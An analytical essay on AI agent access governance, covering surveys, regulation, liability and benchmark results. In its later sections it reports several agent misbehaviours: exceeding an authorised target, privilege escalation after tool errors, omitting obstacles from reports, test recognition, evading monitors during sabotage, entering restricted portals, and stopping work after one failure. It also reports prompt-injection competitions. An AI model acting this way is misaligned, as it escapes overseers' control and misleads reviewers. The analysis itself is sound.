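A marketing employee might click "allow" when a note-taking agent requests access to their work email. Business email services commonly let an administrator list such grants, withdraw them or block them in advance. If the employee instead forwards company documents to a personal account and connects the agent there, the company can't list, withdraw or block the agent's access.

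| Route | Who makes the choice | Who can usually see the connection | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's default | The vendor, unless the customer opts out | The vendor, and an administrator who checks the settings | The vendor, or an administrator if there is an off switch |
| Administrator's approval | IT or security | Anyone who can read the central record | An administrator |
| Developer's MCP server | The developer | The developer, while others may see only the key in a log | The developer, or whoever manages the database's keys |
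| Employee's "allow" | The employee | The employee, and an administrator if it is a work account | The employee, and an administrator if it is a work account |

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives the full results of the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Aembit. Of the 228 IT and security professionals surveyed, 29% were very confident that they could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and 35% were moderately confident. The most common ways of revoking access were disabling the agent's identity or tokens (49%) and shutting down the computing environment it runs in (42%). Shutting down the environment stops the agent, but anyone who has already copied its key can still use it.

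SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 32% of organisations in Cequence's survey could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 55% needed hours and manual steps. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 600 security chiefs surveyed by the security company Trellix took an average of 15 hours to detect and respond. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so a response this slow mainly helps against longer-running harm, such as the Drift thefts, which lasted at least ten days.

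### Why broad access is the easier choice

Narrow access takes work to set up. In Baron's survey, 43% of respondents said that authentication for a typical agent took between one and ten days of engineering. Another 17% said it took less than a day, 7% said more than ten days, and 32% did not know. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions become practical shortcuts when the work takes several days, which is a plausible inference.

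Suppose a developer would need five days, at £500 a day, to set up a narrow account for the shop's support agent, but could paste in the administrator key in five minutes. If the administrator key adds a 1% chance each year of a £1 million loss, its expected cost is £10,000 a year, four times the one-off £2,500 for the narrow account. The shop as a whole should therefore pay for the narrow account. But the developer's team has a deadline, and using the administrator key lets it finish a week earlier. In 99 years out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and when something does, the loss probably comes out of somebody else's budget.

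Security teams often have the opposite incentive. A security chief will have to explain what happened if an agent leaks customer records, but will get no credit if it speeds up refunds. Pogorelec reports that the security chiefs in Trellix's survey worry about their own liability for agents. Someone in that position has a reason to refuse sensible requests as well as reckless ones.

Companies can also plan to narrow the access later and never do it. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, says that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Organisations therefore decide to restrict the agent once they understand it better, Nandakumara says, "but that day rarely comes."

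Illumio's survey offers some support for this. It covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Zorz reports that 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, and Lagonsin reports that 56% were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. Accepting more risk can be reasonable if the tools are useful enough, but less so if the people who accept it are not the ones exposed to it.

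Some of the people exposed are outside the company. If the support agent discloses a customer's home address, the customer suffers most of the harm. A shop owner who approved every connection and paid for every loss to the business could therefore still grant too much access, unless the law or the loss of customers made the owner pay for customers' harm too.

### The teams that decide and the teams that answer

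Baron's survey is the most direct evidence on which role owns the decision. Asked which team was primarily responsible for deciding how agents authenticate and access systems, 28% of respondents named security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% a specialist identity team. Another 9% said there was no clear owner.

Another question in the survey was who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 28% said security or IT, 25% said development or engineering, 18% said business or product owners, and 15% were unsure.

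Security and IT therefore control agents' access at 47% of the organisations but answer for agents' mistakes at only 28%. At 19% of the organisations or more, security or IT controls access but somebody else answers for the mistakes, or nobody knows who does. The 19% minimum assumes that every organisation in the 28% is also in the 47%. The share could be much higher, because the published results do not show how individual organisations answered both questions. The respondents worked in IT and security themselves, so they may have been more willing to blame other departments.

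Dividing the two jobs isn't always a mistake. Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved the agent's purpose should own the outcome, while the security chief should own what the agent can access and how quickly somebody can stop it. In his view, security ends up owning business decisions by default when a company names nobody else.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC has a similar arrangement in Singapore for agents that draft internal reports, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. A "use case owner" confirms that the agent serves a real need and remains accountable for how people use it. A technology risk team advises on access rights and data sources, and an engineering team builds and monitors the agent. Staff must review a draft before they use it.

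This gives the person who wants the agent a reason to care about the damage it could do. But the risk team's advice is only useful if the owner follows it or somebody can overrule the owner. The case study does not describe what happens when the owner and the risk team disagree. Drafting internal reports is also a fairly safe job for an agent. An owner whose bonus depended on an agent that pays suppliers would be under more pressure to ignore the advice.

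### Agents nobody knew about

Someone has to know that an agent exists before anyone can take responsibility for its access. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) summarises a January 2026 online survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

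The 82% are organisations that had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so several times. The headline is slightly wrong because those agents were no longer unknown once the companies had found them. The figure may understate the problem, since companies that never look for unknown agents won't find any.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their view of their agents. Since 82% had found an agent they did not know about, at least half of all respondents must be in both groups (68% + 82% − 100% = 50%). Both findings can be true without contradiction, because a company with good discovery tools would find more hidden agents and have better grounds for confidence, but the Cloud Security Alliance treats them as contradictory.

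Unknown agents often outlast their purpose. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. If the shop's marketing employee leaves, for example, the note-taking agent may keep its access to the mailbox until someone thinks to withdraw it. Companies pay more attention to agents when they create them. Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026) reports that 59% document what their agents are for and 68% review permissions. But in an earlier survey commissioned by Oasis Security, another seller of identity software, 78% of organisations had no policies for creating AI identities, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026).

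An organisation may know that an agent exists without knowing what it has done. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed to know how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Okta, which also sells identity software, used stricter wording in its survey of more than 300 security chiefs. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents are, what they can access or what they may do.

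The best-known figure from Illumio's survey, as Zorz reports it, is that at 70% of the organisations, AI now does things on its own that a person had to approve a year earlier. That would include a company that only stopped requiring approval for refunds below £50, which might be a sensible change. In Token's survey, only 13% ran fully autonomous agents, while 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones. Both surveys could be accurate if most of the approvals that companies dropped were for minor actions.

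More worryingly, 26% of Illumio's respondents said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval. The same share were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access permissions without supervision, so at those companies an AI agent might eventually decide what other agents can reach.

Illumio also argues that companies do not act on their own beliefs. In its survey, 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, but only 25% named explicitly defined permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. These answers are less inconsistent than they appear, because containment from outside the AI, one of the most popular choices, also limits what an agent can reach. Illumio sells that kind of containment, so it benefits if companies conclude they need more.

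### What official texts ask for

Most official texts on agents are advice. The strictest comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In May 2026, they recommended never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, few companies should have connected an agent to a production database or a payment account.

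The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent.

1. An organisation wants an agent to manage purchasing approvals and communicate with suppliers. "To reduce friction", it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.
2. It checks these permissions when it deploys the agent, and never again.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent and trust whatever it does.
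4. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and thereby gains the agent's authority.
5. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent at work.

In this example, "the organisation" makes the bad decision. The agencies do not identify who within it wanted less friction, or whether that person would have to explain the payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but do not recommend which role should hold them. They do specify that an agent should not be able to change its own privileges, and that people, rather than the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

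Singapore's advice comes closer to specifying who is responsible. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's January statement, presents the framework as guidance and says that humans are ultimately accountable. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. In its example, senior leaders, such as board members or department heads, define what the company may use agents for and limit the data the agents can access. Product teams then design and test the agents, security teams set the minimum protections, and users have to follow the rules and report problems.

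IMDA also recommends that one central system issue and track every agent's identity, and that each identity be tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Only the first is a person. If one agent supervises another, somebody still has to trace the chain back to a human, and if a department is responsible, everyone in it may assume that a colleague is in charge. A stricter rule would require one named person for each agent and a replacement when that person leaves, which would also help with retiring agents.

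IMDA also recommends that employees who authorise an agent not be able to give it more permissions than they have themselves. This limit does little if the employee already has too much access.

The United States offers less guidance so far. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the standards agency NIST, is considering a project on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions, described in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The centre has published a concept paper and a summary of the comments it received, and is still inviting more. The project might eventually produce practical guidelines, but they don't exist yet for a company that needs to decide this month.

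The EU's AI Act will be binding, though its main duties for deployers cover only high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* gives the Act's definition of a deployer, which includes any person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

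Article 26 therefore requires real people, not just a department, to be responsible for oversight, but it does not specify who chooses the system's connections. Someone could have full authority to stop an agent and no say over the key it received. On one possible reading of "authority", an overseer who cannot narrow an agent's access arguably lacks the authority the job needs.

The EU has also changed the dates by amending the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Under the new dates given in Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Annex III includes recruitment and credit scoring, so these duties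 would probably cover an agent that screens CVs, but probably not the shop's refund agent.

The duty to support AI literacy among staff already applies, and not just to high-risk systems. It might help the marketing employee understand a consent screen, but it does not determine what the agent can reach. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is probably more important for now. It requires organisations to protect personal data with security measures suited to the risk, whether a person or an agent handles the data.

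| Text | Is it binding? | Whom it makes responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | No | Whoever the organisation names in its own policy |
| Singapore's framework | No | Leaders set limits on data access (as an illustration), and a person, department or supervising agent stands behind each identity |
| NIST's project | No, it is still a concept | Nobody yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems | People whom the deployer assigns to oversight |

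Nandakumara says that the UK's senior managers regime and Australia's financial regulator, APRA, both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. The UK regime, which predates today's agents, makes firms assign responsibilities to individual senior managers. Regulators can penalise those managers personally if they fail to take reasonable steps. This gives managers a strong reason to find out what an agent can reach before approving it.

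### Who pays for the damage

Nandakumara told Zorz that regulators and courts have consistently held that a company remains accountable when it deploys an agent, and that "the vendor is never the answer". Two rulings about simpler software support the first claim.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only produced text. But a company held responsible for false statements by its software would struggle to argue that it isn't responsible for payments the software makes.

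*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a decision by Singapore's Court of Appeal, concerned automated trades on a cryptocurrency exchange that went through at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court considered what the programmer knew, because the program did exactly what the programmer had written. That test would be much harder to apply to an agent based on a language model, since nobody writes its individual decisions in advance. Even so, a deployer may not be able to cancel a bad deal just because an agent made it.

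Vendors are responsible for some failures. Replit chose to share one database between testing and production, and only Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak used. A deployer may owe its customers compensation and still have a claim against the vendor, depending on the contract between them. IMDA advises companies to settle security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts with vendors, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. A small shop has little power to negotiate a large vendor's standard terms, so its practical choice is often to give the product less access or not to use it.

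The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim against the maker of a defective product for certain harms, including the destruction of data they do not use for work. Businesses cannot claim under it, so it would not help the shop recover the cost of a deleted order database.

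Insurance may not cover the loss either. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Deleted databases and stolen records more often fall under cyber insurance. A deployer should check whether its cyber policy covers damage by an agent that used valid credentials, since such damage involves no break-in.

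An insurer that had to pay for such losses would have good reason to ask about the agent's permissions before setting a price. In the shop's case, a higher premium for using the administrator key would make the £10,000 annual risk visible in somebody's budget. That might influence the developer's choice more than another policy document would.

### Does central approval drive agents out of sight?

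The obvious remedy is to have one team approve every connection. The usual objection is that people will avoid a slow approval process, leaving the company with the same agents and less knowledge of them. Info-Tech, a research firm quoted by longform.social, also argues that there are too many agents for approval gates to work without halting innovation, and that companies should prioritise continuous oversight.

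Many hidden agents seem to arise without anyone trying to avoid approval, though some people surely do avoid it. In Token's survey, respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), followed by purchased software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows that developers had created (40%). Companies provide many of these tools themselves, and an employee who builds an agent in an approved tool may not have been told that the agent needed separate approval.

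The survey does not show whether companies with strict approval have more hidden agents than lenient ones. That would require comparing the counts at both, and strict companies might find more because they search harder.

The better reply to the objection is that central approval can be faster for some agents than for others. IMDA describes how MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels by factors such as their permissions, their data and how closely people supervise them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an established impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to a team that reviews the company's systems as a whole. MSD will not enable the highest levels until software can enforce the company's rules while the agents run.

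MSD also deals with vendors' defaults by restricting agents in purchased software to that vendor's own product unless it decides otherwise. Under this rule, an assistant in the shop's accounting software could read the accounts but not open the mailbox or the order database. The shop would not have to evaluate every new feature on the day it appeared.

The case study reports no results, so it does not show that the design has reduced the number of hidden agents at MSD. The design still makes sense, because employees have much less reason to avoid approval for a read-only agent if it takes an hour than if it takes six weeks. The company also has to classify agents honestly, because a team in a hurry will be tempted to describe its agent as low-risk.

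Companies can also control access at the systems agents connect to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents and refusing any agent or key that is not in it. If the shop's order database did this, the developer could still install any MCP server, but the database would refuse the agent until someone registered it. The rule works less well when an agent uses an employee's login. The database would treat the agent as the employee, and the shop might notice only if that employee suddenly appeared to be reading thousands of orders an hour.

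## Do connections matter more than the model?

Many security specialists think that controlling access is the main way to limit an agent's risk. OpenAI instead emphasises the model's underlying alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developer and users intend. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the company calls this alignment "the main lever for avoiding misalignment harm", as quoted in Transformer, a publication about AI.

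The two views conflict less than they appear to. Misalignment harm includes damage by an agent that deliberately goes beyond its task, but not damage by a thief who uses the agent's key, and it may not include an honest mistake about a customer's order. The model also mostly affects how often an agent does something wrong, while the agent's connections limit how much damage it can do each time. The expected loss is roughly that frequency multiplied by the damage each time, so neither the model nor the connections matter more in every case.

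### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing. Suppose someone asks a model for an email telling a colleague that a deadline is close and asking them to open the attachment. This is normal office mail if the attachment is a schedule, but an attack if it is malware. The model has no access to the attachment, so it cannot distinguish the two cases, and the only way to stop it helping with phishing would be to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners.

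The essay's argument is convincing for misuse, its main subject, but weaker for agents that fail during legitimate work. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it applies "less strongly" to accidents and prompt injection, and they do not analyse either in full. In these cases, the model often has the information it needs to avoid the failure. For instance, if a customer's message contains a planted instruction, the model reads that instruction, and a developer can train the model to ignore it.

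Narrowing an agent's access can reduce the harm from each error, but it can also make errors more common, because the agent loses context with every connection the deployer removes. If the online shop's agent can look up order 4417, it can confirm that the customer bought a kettle. Without that connection, it has to take the customer's word for it.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who works on AI law and policy, replied to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agrees with many of its points, but argues that some safety measures make most sense in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His argument is hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite reject it, since they say that aligning models has some use.

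The remaining disagreement is partly about the difference between judging safety and improving it. Nobody can say how safe a car is without knowing where and how people will drive it, but better brakes make it safer on almost any road. Similarly, a model that resists planted instructions improves safety for nearly every deployer, even though its developer cannot tell any of them how safe their agent will be.

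*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Upstream safety is the work a developer does on a general-purpose model before anyone knows how people will use it. Downstream safety is the older engineering practice of assessing a complete system where it will operate. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail person. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

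McDermid and colleagues also explain why certifying a part in advance is difficult. They describe an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle alone, or in another arrangement. An analyst who assesses the motor on its own has to consider all of these designs, which is harder than assessing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a developer's safety tests are bound to miss most of them.

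Other industries that deal with dangerous products make operators, as well as manufacturers, responsible for safety. Airlines must run their own safety-management systems, even though Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. In 2011, American regulators told banks to manage the risks of the statistical models they use, including those they buy from vendors. These precedents are a good reason for deployers to employ people who understand agents. They do not show that the operator's choices matter more than the manufacturer's, because regulators also inspect aircraft designs thoroughly before airlines can fly them.

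### How access and error rates multiply

Suppose a retailer's agent issues 10,000 refunds a year and gets 0.2% of them wrong, losing an average of $1,500 per error. The retailer could switch to a better model that gets only 0.05% wrong. It could also impose a cap that reduces the loss per error to $100.

*expected loss = number of refunds × error rate × loss per error*

| | $1,500 per error | $100 per error, with a cap |
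|---|---|---|
| Error rate of 0.2% (20 errors) | $30,000 | $2,000 |
| Error rate of 0.05% (5 errors) | $7,500 | $500 |

The cap divides the loss by 15, the better model divides it by 4, and the two together divide it by 60. The cap has the larger effect in this example only because of the numbers chosen. A model with an error rate below about 0.013% would reduce the loss more than the cap does.

The saving from each measure also depends on whether the other is already in place. The better model saves $22,500 a year without the cap, but only $1,500 with it. The cap saves $28,000 with the old model and $7,000 with the better one. The savings from each measure on its own add up to $50,500, more than the original loss of $30,000. It therefore makes no sense to ask how much of that loss was due to the model and how much to the agent's access.

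A cap also costs money. If staff had to handle 500 larger refunds a year at $6 each, the cap would cost $3,000 a year. It would still be worthwhile with either model in the table. But if a later model made only one error in 10,000 refunds, the cap would save only $1,400, and preventing ordinary mistakes would no longer be enough to justify it.

Attacks are a reason to keep the cap anyway. The calculation uses an error rate measured with ordinary customers, but an attacker who finds a message that fools the agent can send it repeatedly. A thousand fraudulent refunds in one night would cost $1.5 million without the cap and $100,000 with it. The retailer would also want a limit on total refunds per day, because a cap on each refund doesn't limit how many the agent issues.

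Deployers can reduce the expected loss from a connection to zero by withholding it, whereas no developer can promise a model that never makes mistakes. This is a strong argument for removing access that an agent does not need, but not for removing the refund tool from an agent that handles refunds.

### How much models differ

OpenAI's own tests suggest that a newer model can be much safer than its predecessor with the same access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and significantly less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often for more serious misaligned behaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target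 48% of the time in one test, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Progress since then has been less even. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This is a concern for deployers who rely on staff to review an agent's work, because a reviewer may approve a report that leaves out the problem.

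OpenAI sells these models and chose the tests. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too pessimistic, but a deployer has no easy way to check. Test recognition is probably a bigger problem for measuring deliberate misbehaviour than ordinary mistakes, since a model that confuses two customers in a test will presumably confuse them at work too. A spending cap is far easier to verify, because an engineer can try to exceed it and see whether the payment fails.

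Public competitions reduce the reliance on developers' tests of their own models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 succeeded, and nearly all of the agents broke most of the rules within 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Those models are now old, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the most capable model is also the most resistant.

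The most direct evidence on how models use authority comes from ToolPrivBench, the set of 544 tasks on which Parkinson and colleagues tested their privilege labels. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) created it and tested eleven models on it in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. In one illustration, an agent has to answer a question about a user's calendar. It can use a tool that reads only the calendar, or one that also opens emails and files.

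Each task had three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and human reviewers checked that all six could do the job. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, above 30% for six of the eleven models, and 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

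Most of the cases in which agents used a powerful tool too early followed a temporary error from an ordinary tool. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 of the 544 tasks, but did so after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more and after trying two in another 35. When Parkinson and colleagues reran the tasks in October 2026, Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful tool too early in 63.4% of them, compared with 6.1% when every tool worked the first time. A deployer could therefore prevent many of these choices by making the ordinary tools more reliable, without changing the model or its permissions.

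The deployer's instructions also make a large difference. Parkinson and colleagues told Qwen3-30B-A3B to prefer the least powerful tool and labelled each tool with its power and cost. This cut the share of tasks in which the model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones from 63.4% to 6.8%. The share in which it used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 87.7% to 67.5%. In one task, another model, Qwen3.5-397B, was given only the labels. It tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got an error each time, and then forced the change through with a powerful tool. When it was given the instruction as well, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

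A cautious model, like narrow access, can mean that less work gets done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in 1.5% of tasks, the lowest rate of the eight models that Parkinson and colleagues tested, but it completed only 19.9% of its tasks. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, although a second attempt would have succeeded. When given the instruction to prefer low privilege, which includes advice to retry, Claude completed 32%. A deployer who compared models only on how often they misuse power would choose Claude and might then be disappointed by how little it finished.

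Results for a single model can also vary a lot between studies. Yang and colleagues report a misuse rate of 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% when they reran the same tasks. In the rerun, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, which kept its misuse rate low but did not make it a good agent. The two studies agree much better on Claude, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

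### Why a share of variance depends on what is compared

Researchers sometimes compare two factors by how much of the variance in results each one explains. These shares depend on which models and settings the comparison includes. Across the four refund losses, the cap explains about 55% of the variance and the model about 26%, and the rest comes from how the two combine. If the weaker model got 2% of refunds wrong instead of 0.2%, its losses would rise to $300,000 without the cap and $20,000 with it. The model would then explain 38% of the variance and the cap 32%.

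The cap still divides every loss by 15, so it works as well as before. Its share of the variance is smaller only because the two models now differ more. If every retailer in the comparison had the cap, it would explain none of the variance, even though it would still prevent 14 of every 15 dollars of loss.

The same caution applies to the shares that Wang and colleagues report, 75% for differences between replications and 2% for differences between models. They compared five fairly recent models across a very wide range of incidents. In ToolPrivBench, by contrast, the tasks all have the same structure and the models range from small open ones to some much larger ones. In the rerun by Parkinson and colleagues, the average rate of premature use varied only from 24% in healthcare to 32% in media, while the rates for individual models ranged from 1.5% to 63.4%. Somebody who read only that study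 might conclude that the model is nearly all that matters.

Connections also matter. A task's subject area is not the same as an agent's access, and every agent in the benchmark could reach three tools it did not need. Removing those tools would have reduced the misuse rate to zero for every model. The rate also varied with the type of power a tool gave. Qwen3-8B misused tools that bypassed a safety check in 87% of the relevant tasks, and tools that affected more users or systems than necessary in 37%.

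Whether connections matter more than the model depends on the options a deployer has. A company choosing between two leading models may find that they make similar numbers of mistakes, while the access it could grant ranges from reading one folder to administering an entire cloud account, so its choice of connections would probably matter more. A company that wants to save money by replacing a leading model with a small open one faces a much larger difference between models, and should test both on its own work before it decides.

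### Better models get more access

Deployers usually change an agent's access when they change its model. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it invited users to delegate with more confidence. Giving more responsibility to an agent that makes fewer mistakes is reasonable, but the extra access can cancel out the improvement. Suppose the retailer starts with the weaker model and the cap, and expects to lose $2,000 a year. If it switches to the better model and removes the cap because it decides the cap is no longer necessary, its expected loss rises to $7,500.

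The retailer saves $3,000 in staff time, but that does not cover the extra $5,500 in losses. Removing the cap would make more sense with the later model that makes one error in 10,000 refunds, because the expected loss would be $1,500 and the retailer would still save the staff time. A deployer should therefore decide whether to widen access based on its own measured error rate and what a successful attack could cost, rather than on a general impression that the new model is better.

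Supporters of better models can fairly reply that companies often adopt them in order to give them more access. A company that never widened access would get little benefit from models that can do harder work. Supporters of tight access can reply that the loss in this example rose only because somebody removed the cap. The example supports both arguments because the outcome depends on both the better model and the removal of the cap.

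Companies tend to give better models more access, which also makes incident records harder to interpret. If they use their best models for payments and production systems, and older ones for drafting emails, the best models may be involved in more serious incidents. Similarly, intensive care units have higher death rates than ordinary hospital wards because their patients are sicker, not because the care is worse. Teleport's survey does not resolve this problem because it gives no incident rates by model.

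### Some jobs need dangerous access

A cap suits refunds because most of them are small. But an agent that removes obsolete cloud servers has to be able to delete servers. Better permissions can keep it out of other accounts, but it can still delete the wrong server. The remaining risk depends on the model's judgement, on backups, and on whether a person checks the action first.

Security testing is an extreme case. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company that wants an agent to test its defences has to supply some of those tools and access, so it has good reason to care whether the agent stays on its authorised target. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra did, but GPT-5.6 Sol often did not.

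The best reply from those who think connections matter more is that even dangerous jobs seldom need all their access at once. The company can run the test on a copy of its network, with no route to the real one. It can let the server agent delete only servers that a person has marked as obsolete. These limits take work to set up and will sometimes get in the way, but they reduce how much depends on the model's judgement.

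A deployer may have to leave a powerful tool connected for rare emergencies. A database agent, for example, might need an administrator tool during a real outage, when the ordinary tools are not enough. ToolPrivBench is most relevant to these cases because it measures whether a model will use such a tool after a brief fault that a second attempt would fix. Yang and colleagues found that general safety training does not reliably prevent this, and that instructions give only limited help once tools start failing. Training models specifically to prefer the less powerful tool worked much better, but developers can do this more easily than most deployers can.

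### When one error reaches every deployer

McDermid and colleagues suggest that people who assess AI safeguards should borrow the idea of a common mode failure, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. One example is Boeing's 737 MAX, where a flaw in the flight-control software contributed to crashes at two airlines in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Neither airline had designed the software, and operating the aircraft carefully was a poor substitute for fixing it.

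A popular language model creates a similar risk. If 1,000 retailers use the same model, an attacker who finds a message that fools one retailer's agent can try it on the other 999. A fix by the developer can also protect all of them. In the refund example, the better model would save each retailer $22,500 a year, or $22.5 million in total. A cap would save $28,000 at each retailer that adopted it, so caps would save more in total only if at least 804 retailers added one. Many small retailers would probably never do so.

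This is the strongest argument for working on the model, and a single deployer can easily miss it. However, it supports fixing problems at any company that serves many customers, not only at the model's developer. If all 1,000 retailers used the same payment provider, the provider could apply the cap to every agent's key by default and save $28 million. Replit did something similar when it separated its customers' test databases from their live ones.

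Connections can also fail in the same way at many organisations. Every Replit customer who relied on the shared database was exposed to the same accident, and the thieves who took Drift's tokens could reach hundreds of companies. Choosing a different model would not have made those connections safe. But differences in access offer some protection against a shared model error, because a message that fools every agent will do little damage at retailers whose agents can only send refunds to the original card.

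### Capable models can find unintended routes

*AI Safety Is a Category Error* presents the purest version of the case for controlling the system. The essay describes an app whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However intelligent its model is, the app can only label pictures.

This is correct, but the app is safe because it is not an agent in any useful sense. An agent with a command shell, a browser and a network connection can take more actions than anyone can list. A more capable model can use more of those actions to get around restrictions. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, agents used a saved browser sign-in to enter restricted government portals and coordinated over a message board that nobody had assigned to them.

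An agent can get around a restriction without any bad intention. Suppose a customer is owed $1,500 and the refund agent can pay only $100 at a time. A resourceful agent might send 15 payments of $100 to be helpful, while a less capable one might never find this workaround. A limit on the total refunded for each order would prevent it, but somebody has to foresee the need for that limit.

Capability can therefore increase risk even when the agent's permissions stay the same. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, so a restriction that depends on flawless software may not hold against it. OpenAI also reports that the model is better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. A deployer has to hope that this improvement outweighs the risk from the model's greater capability.

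OpenAI calls alignment the primary lever, but it has evidently decided that it needs other controls as well. It isolates GPT-6 Astra more strictly inside the company and monitors the model's tool use in customer deployments, which takes considerable computing power. Monitoring has limits too, since OpenAI found that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage.

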